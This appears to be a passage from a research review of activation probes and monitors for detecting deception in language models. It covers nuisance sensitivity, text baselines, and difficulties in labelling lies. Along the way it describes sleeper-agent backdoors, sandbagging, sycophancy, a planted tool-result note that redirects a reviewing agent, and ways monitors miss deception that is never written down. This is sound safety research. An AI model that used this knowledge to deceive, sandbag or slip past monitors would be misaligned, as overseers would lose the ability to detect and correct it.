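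The judges make mistakes, and their agreement ranged from poor to moderate. On the restaurant reviews, where human labels exist, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all judged pairs. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, at most 10% of the reversed opinions got past both judges. However, when two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits, they judged that 12% to 22% had changed the opinion or a fact, or were broken text.

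For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 linear probes, one for each combination of seven layers and ten variants of three standard fitting methods, and repeated this on three training samples of 2,000 texts. In the main experiment, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. This is close to the natural rate for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, but it is an artificial stress test for the first-person setting.

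Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips the nuisance, divided by the average gap between texts with and without the target. At 0, the edits have no net effect. At 1, they move the score as far as a change in the target would. The table gives the range among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01:

| Target and nuisance | Qwen, best AUROC | Qwen, sensitivity | Gemma, best AUROC | Gemma, sensitivity |
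|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 (9 probes) | 0.979 | 0.25–0.63 (8 probes) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 (65 probes) | 0.998 | 0.11–0.33 (61 probes) |
| Negative review, negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 (45 probes) | 0.994 | 0.02–0.11 (60 probes) |
| Negative review, first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 (27 probes) | 0.994 | 0.06–0.25 (49 probes) |

With some of the restaurant probes on Qwen, then, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score most of the way to the other class. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06, so the probes were not reacting to just any change in the text. (The people who rewrote the restaurant reviews changed more words than the placebo edits did, so the comparison is less exact there.)

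Convergent evidence would not have exposed the problem. All the restaurant probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 on the same scale. Their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89, and many of them measured food as well as service.

AUROC did not reliably predict which probes had the problem. Among probes with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on the restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive, to +0.38 for Gemma on the biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive. Many of the probes are close variants of one another, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but a developer cannot assume that the most accurate probe is the least sensitive to the nuisance property.

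### Where the dependence comes from

The two sets of product review edits indicate that the correlation in the training data created the dependence, even on a feature that normally has nothing to do with sentiment. In the original reviews, negation is far more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), whereas first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Probes that absorbed whatever naturally accompanies the target should therefore depend more on negation. But when Klein imposed the same 90% agreement on both features, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

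When Klein trained the probes on data in which target and nuisance were unrelated, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both sets of product reviews. Some shift remained for the restaurant reviews, where some of the best Qwen probes still had a sensitivity of up to 0.28. Shifts in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in the average. A typical Qwen probe had a net shift of 0.07, but the average size of its shifts was 0.25. This may be partly because the directions for food and service in the models' activations overlap, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Balancing the data makes the nuisance useless for predicting the target, but it cannot make the model represent the two opinions separately.

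### A cheaper way to choose a probe

Making and checking edits takes work, so Klein also tested a selection rule that doesn't need them. The developer labels the nuisance in the development data, keeps only the texts where target and nuisance disagree, and picks the probe with the highest AUROC on those texts. For restaurants, these are reviews that praise the service and criticize the food, or the reverse, and they are so rare that they barely affect the overall AUROC. Restaurant probes on Qwen with an overall AUROC within 0.01 of the best had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.69 on these reviews, which is close to chance.

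The table compares the probe with the highest overall AUROC, which is the usual choice, with the probe chosen under Klein's rule. The last column adds probes that Klein fitted after removing from the activations the directions associated with the nuisance. The change in overall AUROC is in brackets.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Sensitivity, usual choice | Sensitivity, Klein's rule | Sensitivity, rule with nuisance removed |
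|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Negative review, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
| Negative review, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
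| | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

The rule helps wherever there is much room for improvement, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. It is useful for choosing among probes, but it can't establish that a probe tracks the intended property. For example, a "service" score that reversed the opinion of the food would always be right when the opinions of food and service disagree, and always wrong when they agree.

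The rule hurts performance more when the nuisance is a strong clue to the target. In one test, the probes looked for toxic comments, and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on correlated data, the probes with the best overall AUROC tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. On Qwen, the rule lowered sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.33 and AUROC by 0.018. With the nuisance removed, sensitivity fell to 0.15 and AUROC fell by 0.034. Klein reports this test only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits, which also makes the sensitivity figures less reliable. The ranking result doesn't depend on the edits, and this setting is the closest of Klein's to what a safety monitor does.

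### The prompts used to build a probe

The wording of the prompts can also introduce a nuisance. To detect whether a model recognizes a test, researchers often use the difference between its average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) computes this difference from 16 pairs of prompts, and Anthropic used similar pairs for some of the vectors in its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method does not specify how to word the announcement.

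Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 "wrappers" around identical task text. Each wrapper produced a direction for each model. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts, labeled "testing" or "deployment". The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

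The results below are for four sizes of the model Qwen2.5. All three wrappers describe the test in the same words, as a trial under human supervision, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
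| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested if they used the live task, and less aware if they used the private chat. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within the range across Noël's 36 wrappers, from −0.99 to +0.94.

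Correlations based on four models are fragile, so Noël checked whether they were noise from the choice of test prompts. The slopes that the 36 wrappers produced correlated at 0.78 across random halves of the 400 prompts, so a wrapper's trend was largely repeatable. The sign of the trend also depended on the wrapper in two other model series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

Noël found that two directions from the same wrapper but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37. A low cosine alone doesn't show that two probes measure different things. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied three standard fitting methods to the same labels and got directions with average cosines of 0.02 to 0.30, although all three could predict how a model would resolve a conflict between instructions. But Noël used the same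 fitting method throughout, so a difference in method can't explain the low cosine between wrappers. The wrappers also ranked the models differently.

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018 with one wrapper. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wrappers, assuming models differ as much as published scores suggest. The exact figures come from one small family of models and do not carry over to the other two series, though reliability was low there too.

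Noël also adapted the control task to this kind of probe. Noël took the prompt pairs from one of the published studies and randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example, so the resulting direction had no consistent meaning. These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the reported score is the best across many layers. Another is that the "testing" prompts are multiple-choice questions while the "deployment" prompts are real users' requests, so almost any direction related to format will separate them.

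Models may still represent being tested, and Noël does not claim otherwise. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a large part of the score reflects the measurement method. That is acceptable for an operator who has fixed one direction and checked its alarms on labelled traffic, but it rules out using the score to claim that one model is more aware of tests than another.

### Nuisances that nobody has named

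Klein's tests can rule out a probe's dependence only on the nuisance variables that someone thought to name. A probe for harmful requests might pass a test for reliance on violent vocabulary and still depend on the language of the request or on formatting common in jailbreaks. Developers can add more variables when they find errors once the probe is in use, which is one reason Messick describes validation as a continuing process.

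It is also unclear how far the results extend to other monitors. Klein studied only linear probes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly averaged the activations over tokens. Nobody can infer from this how much an attention probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a probe on a much larger model depends on a nuisance. They can find out with the same edits, though, because the test needs only the monitor's scores before and after an edit, however the monitor computes them. (Changing the activations instead of the text answers a different question, about what the model uses.)

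Hidden intent is harder to verify than harmfulness. An expert can confirm that a reworded request is still harmful, but if a developer deletes the instruction to lie from a prompt, nobody can confirm from the text that the model's intent stayed the same. Instructed lies are also an extreme case of correlated data. If every lie comes with an instruction to lie and no honest answer does, the developer can neither balance the data nor apply Klein's rule, because both need examples where the two differ. The developer can easily produce one of the two missing kinds of example by telling a model to lie and keeping the answers in which it tells the truth anyway. If the probe gives those answers high scores, it is probably reacting to the instruction. The other kind, which the monitor is meant to detect, is an uninstructed lie that someone has confirmed to be deliberate.

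## Does the monitor add anything to what the text shows?

A probe that reacts to an instruction to lie has detected something anyone could read in the prompt. Whether this is a problem depends on why the developer wants an activation monitor. It hardly matters if the goal is to save compute. Gao measured the overhead of copying one layer's activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model and found no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% slowdown for eight at once. A monitor with so little overhead can be useful as a first filter before a language model, even if it catches nothing the language model would miss.

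Other developers want activation monitors because they expect a model's internal state to contain information that its text does not. They need evidence that the monitor uses that information. A high AUROC is not enough, because a monitor that relies entirely on what is in the text can have one too.

### Why an unlimited reader gains nothing

A model's activations are the result of a fixed calculation on the text it has processed. Let $O$ be that text, $f$ the calculation and $A$ the activations, so that $A = f(O)$. Gao points out that any alarm rule $h$ that uses the activations is then also a rule that uses the text:

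$$h(A) = h(f(O))$$

An observer with the full text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could run the calculation and get the same activations. In the notation of information theory, if $Y$ is the target property, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

which means that $A$ carries no further information about $Y$ for someone who already has $O$. The argument covers deceptive intent as well as harmful requests.

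The argument fails for real monitors because their computing power is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By the standard definition of information, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted messages do, since unlimited computation could break the cipher, but they are worthless to an analyst who can't break it.

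Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error, measured as log loss, that any of these rules achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

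Processing can increase this quantity, as decryption does. A language model's processing can do the same for a probe. Take a coding assistant that reports on its tests, and suppose that these four cases are equally common:

| Test log | Assistant's report | Is the report false? | Activation entry for "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | "Failed" | No | 0 |
| Failed | "Passed" | Yes | 1 |
| Passed | "Failed" | Yes | 1 |
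| Passed | "Passed" | No | 0 |

A linear classifier that scores the log and the report separately and adds the scores can't beat chance at predicting whether the report is false, so the text gives it 0 bits of usable information. If the monitored model has compared the log with the report and stored the result in one activation entry, the same classifier can get the full 1 bit from that entry. But a language model that reads the transcript can make the comparison itself, so the activation entry adds nothing for it.

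### Readers who see only part of the input

The ceiling also assumes that the observer sees the model's entire input. Suppose that in half of all cases the developer uses a system prompt, which the user doesn't see, to instruct a model to do badly on a test. A monitoring company that sees only the test questions, which are the same in both halves, can't rank the cases better than chance. A probe on the activations for those questions might reach an AUROC of 1, because the model had already processed the system prompt. If the company can also read the system prompt, the probe no longer has an advantage.

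Such a probe is useful to anyone who can't obtain the system prompt, but it is not evidence that the activations reveal an intention that the text lacks. Gao requires developers to state any such omission with the result.

When a model reasons before it acts, it is easy to miss that a text baseline leaves out the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses word statistics from the prompt. The probes predict whether the model will decide to intervene only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons, but much better afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model forms part of its decision while reasoning, which is plausible. But the classifier doesn't use the reasoning text, so the comparison doesn't show whether someone could have read the decision there.

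### What a fair text baseline looks like

A developer who claims that a monitor benefits from access to a model's internal representations should have to report a text-only baseline, like the text monitors Gao used. The baseline should be trained on the same examples as the activation monitor and be about as capable as whatever the operator would otherwise use.

Weak baselines are common. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses monitors to stop agents' runs early when they are likely to fail. On one shopping benchmark, an activation probe achieved savings of 41.6%, against 9.9% for a monitor of the agent's behaviour, and adding the behavioural features to the probe did not improve it. This is good evidence that the activations contain more information than those features. But the features were chosen because they take little compute, and a language model reading the run might have extracted more.

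Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested detectors on lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the detectors the text of the reply, then the probabilities the model assigned to its words, then one hidden layer after another, starting from the output. Adding the first of these layers made the crucial difference. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. The detectors had at most 30,000 parameters, so a result in favour of hidden layers is weak evidence of what a large language model could have detected from the reply.

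The calculation matters as well as the baseline. Suppose that a text monitor catches 80 of 100 attacks and an activation monitor catches 70. The activations seem to be worse. But if 15 of the 70 are attacks that the text monitor missed, the two together catch 95. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring this directly. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the activations and another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activations, and subtract:

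$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; A]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

They applied the method to ELMo, the language model in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, with each word's fixed vector as the baseline. Under ordinary subtraction, ELMo's second layer added 0.16 bits about parts of speech. Under conditional probing it added 0.20 bits, nearly as much as the first layer's 0.22. The second layer had lost some of what the word alone indicates, and ordinary subtraction deducted that loss from its score. Parrack and colleagues use a similar measure for deception probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this measure as how much better a monitor does when it sees the probe's scores than when it doesn't.

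A text baseline can change the interpretation of an impressive result. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined tools in which one language model describes another's activations in words. An existing benchmark asked the tools for facts about something in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text and no activations:

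| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, trained to read activations from every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, reads one token's activations without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then passed the reconstruction to a language model. This indirect method scored higher than LIT on four of the six kinds of question. In a further experiment, the describing model had learned facts that the monitored model had not, and it tended to use those facts in its answers. High accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tool reports information held in the monitored model.

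### Taking the evidence out of the text

Another approach is to remove the text that reveals the behaviour and test whether the probe still detects it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Filtering out revealing text, such as a system prompt or chain of thought that mentioned the behaviour, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

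The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour. These showed the behaviour without ever putting it into words. The probes did much worse on them than in the unfiltered tests:

| Target | AUROC, unfiltered text | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

A score of 0.51 is practically chance, so nobody should rely on such a probe to catch sandbagging that the model never mentions. The score is weaker evidence that the activations contain no trace of sandbagging, because a model trained to sandbag may represent it differently from a model prompted to sandbag, and a linear probe may miss what another monitor could read. The 0.58 for bias is also hard to interpret without a text baseline on the same outputs. If a text monitor scored 0.50 on them, the probe's extra 0.08 would probably come from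 the activations. If it scored 0.58, there would be no sign that the activations added anything.

Researchers routinely filter out this kind of evidence when they test monitors that read a model's output. A probe tested on unfiltered text therefore has an advantage over a text monitor tested on filtered text. Several kinds of lie detector show a similar weakness. Kretschmar and colleagues tested them on seven types of lie, and according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal.

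*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop. Its probes for malicious intent went from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words, so the probes clearly depended on those words. But chance is 0.5, and reversing the scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The activations still separated the two groups, though in the wrong direction for the probe, so the result doesn't show that they contained only information about vocabulary.

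### Original runs and replays

The most careful test so far keeps the text almost constant and changes the computation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a monitor needs activations from the run in which the model made its decision, or whether activations from another run over similar text are enough.

Oldfield and colleagues' first task concerns sycophancy. A model reads an anecdote from an online forum and decides whether its author was in the wrong, while the user hints at one of the two answers. The researchers ran each case with and without the hint and kept those in which the hinted model gave the hinted answer. The monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Every transcript shows the user suggesting an answer and the model agreeing, so the text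 doesn't state whether the hint changed the answer. The researchers can find out by running the model again without it.

In the second task, an agent reviews a proposed code change. Its instructions are to reject by default, but the tool result contains a planted note claiming that a human reviewer has approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor predicts which of the accepted changes the agent would have rejected without the note. In both tasks, the models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning.

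The monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. These weights stay off until the model has answered. The researchers then add a question, such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", switch on the weights and train them to answer yes or no. The monitor can use activations from every layer and every token in the interaction, so a failure can't be due to choosing a poor layer.

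Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested separate monitors on four versions of each interaction, always to predict what happened in the original run:

- **Original:** the activations from the run itself.
- **Paraphrased:** a language model rewords the anecdote, or the instructions to the agent, and the tool result has a different format.
- **Reformatted:** the wording stays the same, but the whole exchange appears inside one user message.
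- **Replayed:** the exchange keeps its wording and format, with an added system prompt saying that it is a replay.

They added two baselines. In one, they simply asked the model the monitor's question, with no training. The other, the answer margin, uses only the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. If it preferred the hinted answer by 55% to 45%, the hint may well have tipped the balance, which is less likely at 99% to 1%. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five training runs:

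| Monitor | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Agent, Qwen3-14B | Agent, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
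| Replayed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

(The larger two models accepted or rejected nearly every code change, so the agent task has results for only two.)

The original activations beat the best of the three altered versions in every column, but only by 0.004 to 0.014. The 95% confidence interval for this advantage excludes zero in five of the six columns. The five runs used reshuffled versions of the same cases, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. At a fixed threshold, the advantage in F1 was a little larger on sycophancy, up to 0.04, and 0.01 or less on the agent task. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target cases caught.

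Paraphrasing lowered AUROC more, by up to 0.10. That comparison is harder to interpret because paraphrasing removes the exact wording along with the original computation, and the wording may have influenced the answer.

Monitors can read at least some information that isn't in the text. Oldfield and colleagues showed this on Qwen3-14B by adding a random vector to its activations at the answer token, or subtracting it, and training monitors to tell the two cases apart. The monitors succeeded, though nothing in the text could help them. A planted vector is artificial, so this doesn't prove that they could read a naturally occurring intention, but it rules out the simplest explanation for the small advantage, which is that monitors can't read anything beyond the text.

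The answer margin is worth including alongside the text baseline in any such evaluation. It takes no training, and on sycophancy it came within 0.05 of the best monitor. On the agent task it was nearly useless for Qwen and slightly better than the original-run monitor for Gemma, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. It isn't part of the transcript, but a developer can get it without a probe. It also requires two short answers to compare, and Oldfield and colleagues warn that it may not work for behaviour that unfolds over a long task.

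In each altered version, however, the same model processes the text again and the monitor reads the resulting activations, so none of them is a text-only monitor. This is close to what the unlimited reader does in Gao's argument, and it requires the model's weights. The experiment therefore shows that a second run can largely replace the original one, but not that a different model or a person could do as well from the transcript.

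### Two readings of the small advantage

On one reading, most of what activation monitors detect is available from the text, so internal access adds little. Oldfield and colleagues' averages fit this view, as does *Would this change your answer?* (2026). The paper tests claims about whether a specific edit to a prompt would change how often a model shows some behaviour. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The researchers label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15, so the labels don't depend on anyone's explanation. Oldfield and colleagues report that methods with access to activations did no better on these tests than methods without.

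Alternatively, the internals may matter in some cases, but averaging over all cases makes their effect look small. If the activations raised accuracy by 10 points on 15% of cases and did nothing for the rest, the overall gain would be only 1.5 points.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested how well probes could predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's activations often did as well as probes on the model's own, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the models differed, probes on the model's own activations had a consistent advantage for factual questions but none for mathematics. On one of the two mathematics datasets, probes on the other models' activations mostly did better. Access to a model's internals might therefore help a lot in predicting some things and not at all in predicting others.

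Oldfield and colleagues looked for hidden cases in a similar way. They picked out those where paraphrasing changed the label, meaning that the model's answer without the hint depended on the anecdote's wording. These made up 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases. Every monitor did worse on them, but the original-run monitor did best for all four models, often with a larger lead than it had overall. The answer margin's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. Part of that drop probably comes from how the cases were selected, since a model whose answer changes with the wording is likely to be close to undecided, and the margins then differ less from case to case. The subsets are also small, with 126 to 172 test cases per model.

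To tell the two readings apart, a researcher would have to compare a strong text monitor with and without activations on cases where the text leaves the label in doubt. Activations will add little even in these cases if the first reading is right. If the second is right, the gain will be concentrated in these cases, and how useful it is to an operator will depend on how common they are in real traffic.

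Researchers must choose the cases without looking at the monitors' scores. Suppose two monitors are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. On the cases the first monitor gets wrong, its accuracy is 0% and the second's is 90%, although they are equally good overall. Testing activations only on the text monitor's failures would therefore show a large advantage even if the activations contained nothing beyond what the text shows. Selecting cases by the effect of a paraphrase, as Oldfield and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But their comparison doesn't include a monitor that reads only the text, so it doesn't settle which interpretation is correct.

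The cases must also differ in some detail whose effect a text reader can't work out, or come from versions of the model that have learned different things, because a single model computes the same activations from the same text. For example, two versions might give the same false answer to the same question, one because it never learned the fact and the other despite having learned it. A text monitor must score the two answers equally. An activation monitor that scores the second version's answer higher across many such pairs is using information that isn't in the text.

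## How can a monitor be tested when the hidden state cannot be labelled?

To test whether a deception monitor can tell a lie from an honest mistake, researchers need examples they know to be one or the other. In November 2025, a group of interpretability researchers argued that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the obvious ways of getting them run into the same difficulties. They accept that a deception detector might work, but argue that nobody can currently show that one does.

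### What counts as strategic deception

Strategic deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Much of the misleading behaviour seen in animals is simpler. At the passive level, a stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is watching. At the conditioned level, a dog limps because limping has earned it attention before, and it needs no idea of what its owner believes. At the tactical level, a dog leads a rival away from hidden food, but would go straight to the food if the rival weren't there. Strategic deception has to be at least this sensitive to what others know and want.

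Language models can also mislead people at the conditioned level. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. They don't consider the model deceptive by default, because it says the same thing regardless of its situation or its beliefs about other people, whereas a strategic deceiver would act differently in different circumstances.

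### Why a false statement may not be a lie

Suppose developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain trigger appears. The model may know that its answer is false, it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or it may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. The text is the same in all three cases. Something similar may happen in ordinary chatbots, which sometimes deny abilities they have shown in other conversations. These denials may be a by-product of training models to refuse some requests.

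Role-play creates another ambiguity. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, puts models in situations where they have a reason to lie. In one, the model is responsible for documents at an old facility that has had a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its posture and racing heart, as a novelist would. MASK counts this reply as dishonest. But if Gemini was writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

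The critics also asked several models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. All but one judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini's answers often suggested that an AI safety researcher had written them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models might not have considered realism without being asked.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the critics told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it called itself Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. But it nearly always dropped its MASK personas when a user told it to stop role-playing, and it dropped the Qwen identity on request if the prompt had told it to pretend. The critics conclude that the prompt without an instruction to pretend had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen"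 would be false but not a lie. Gemini may instead obey a plain statement more persistently than an instruction to pretend, though the critics think this less likely.

These ambiguities can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 replies labelled as lies, but 70 of them are really role-play. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag only the other 30, so it would score much worse than a detector that flags fictional settings and catches the 70.

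### Looking for known falsehoods instead of intent

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by trying to detect something simpler, such as statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a detector for them could also help detect deception. For example, an auditor could ask a model about its earlier behaviour and run the detector on the answers.

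One researcher who works on lie detection agrees with the critique and reports slow progress for the reasons it gives, but remains optimistic, largely because of this simpler target. The researcher argues that, for many factual statements, one can measure whether a model believes them. Liars' Bench, the benchmark Kretschmar and colleagues used to test lie detectors, relies on this idea. It asks a model the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If the model answers consistently and later says the opposite, Liars' Bench labels the later statement a lie.

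The critics object that a belief measured in one conversation may not carry over to another, as the Qwen example suggests. A prompt that offers a reason to lie probably won't change what a model believes about the atomic number of chlorine, but it might well change what the model believes about its own identity or situation. The simpler target therefore works best for stable facts about the world, and less well for the claims about a model's own goals that safety researchers most want to check.

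Known falsehoods and deception can also occur without each other. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, points to a reply that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. It believes the last statement is false, but it has already told the reader the truth. An agent can also mislead its user over a long task by leaving things out, without making any false statements. A detector of known falsehoods would miss this unless someone asked the agent the right question afterwards.

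### Taking the label from the chain of thought

When a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But if these statements are the only evidence used for labelling, deceptive sessions without one are labelled honest. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 sessions and writes down its intention in 60 of them. A detector that only recognises written intentions would get a perfect score despite missing 40 cases, while a detector that caught all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms.

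This problem matters less if unwritten deception is rare. The critics think that current models generally need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, and all the most sophisticated examples of deception they know of involve written reasoning. But researchers who find deception by reading the chain of thought would miss deception that is never written there. Future models may also be able to plan more without writing it down, or learn that writing plans down gets them caught.

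### Training models to deceive

If researchers build deception into a model themselves, they should know when it occurs. The best-known of these model organisms are Anthropic's sleeper agents, on which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their probes in April 2024. One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

Anthropic built one of the probes from just two texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. On new prompts, scored before the model had written any code, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. These prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each given with both dates. The probe separated the coding questions by date but not the ordinary ones, so its scores didn't simply track the year. It also didn't separate the coding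 questions by date in a model without the sleeper training. Anthropic reported ROC curves and AUROC, but did not set an alarm threshold and test it on new data.

Other results in the same study suggest that almost any reasonable method would have worked. A probe built from questions that had one obviously false answer and nothing to do with misbehaviour reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In some layers, the presence of the trigger in a coding prompt explained more of the variation in the activations than any other factor. Anthropic warns that the training that created the sleeper agent may also have created this unusually strong signal. The study is good evidence that a probe can find this kind of planted policy, but only weak evidence about deception that arises on its own.

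Fine-tuning rewards a model for producing certain outputs, and the model may learn to produce them without acquiring the belief they are supposed to express. Researchers sometimes try to instil a belief by training a model on invented documents that present a claim as true, but this works only for some claims. They still have to find out whether the model believes the claim, just as they would for any other model.

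In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may therefore be correct. To address this, the researchers trained 13 model organisms that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning but deny them in their answers. One believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes *contente*, the feminine form. When asked for the user's gender, it reasons that it should hide what it knows, then answers that it has no information about this.

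The tests mix questions about the hidden behaviour with similar questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- a language model that reads the chain of thought
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions
- a probe of the kind that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had developed
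- their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, trained on conversations that end with a question about whether the model lied

Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is 0.5. On lies that prompts induced, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the two older detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the Did-You-Lie probe fell to 0.65. The language model reading the chain of thought scored 0.82, but they point out that the comparison favours the language model because they had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie.

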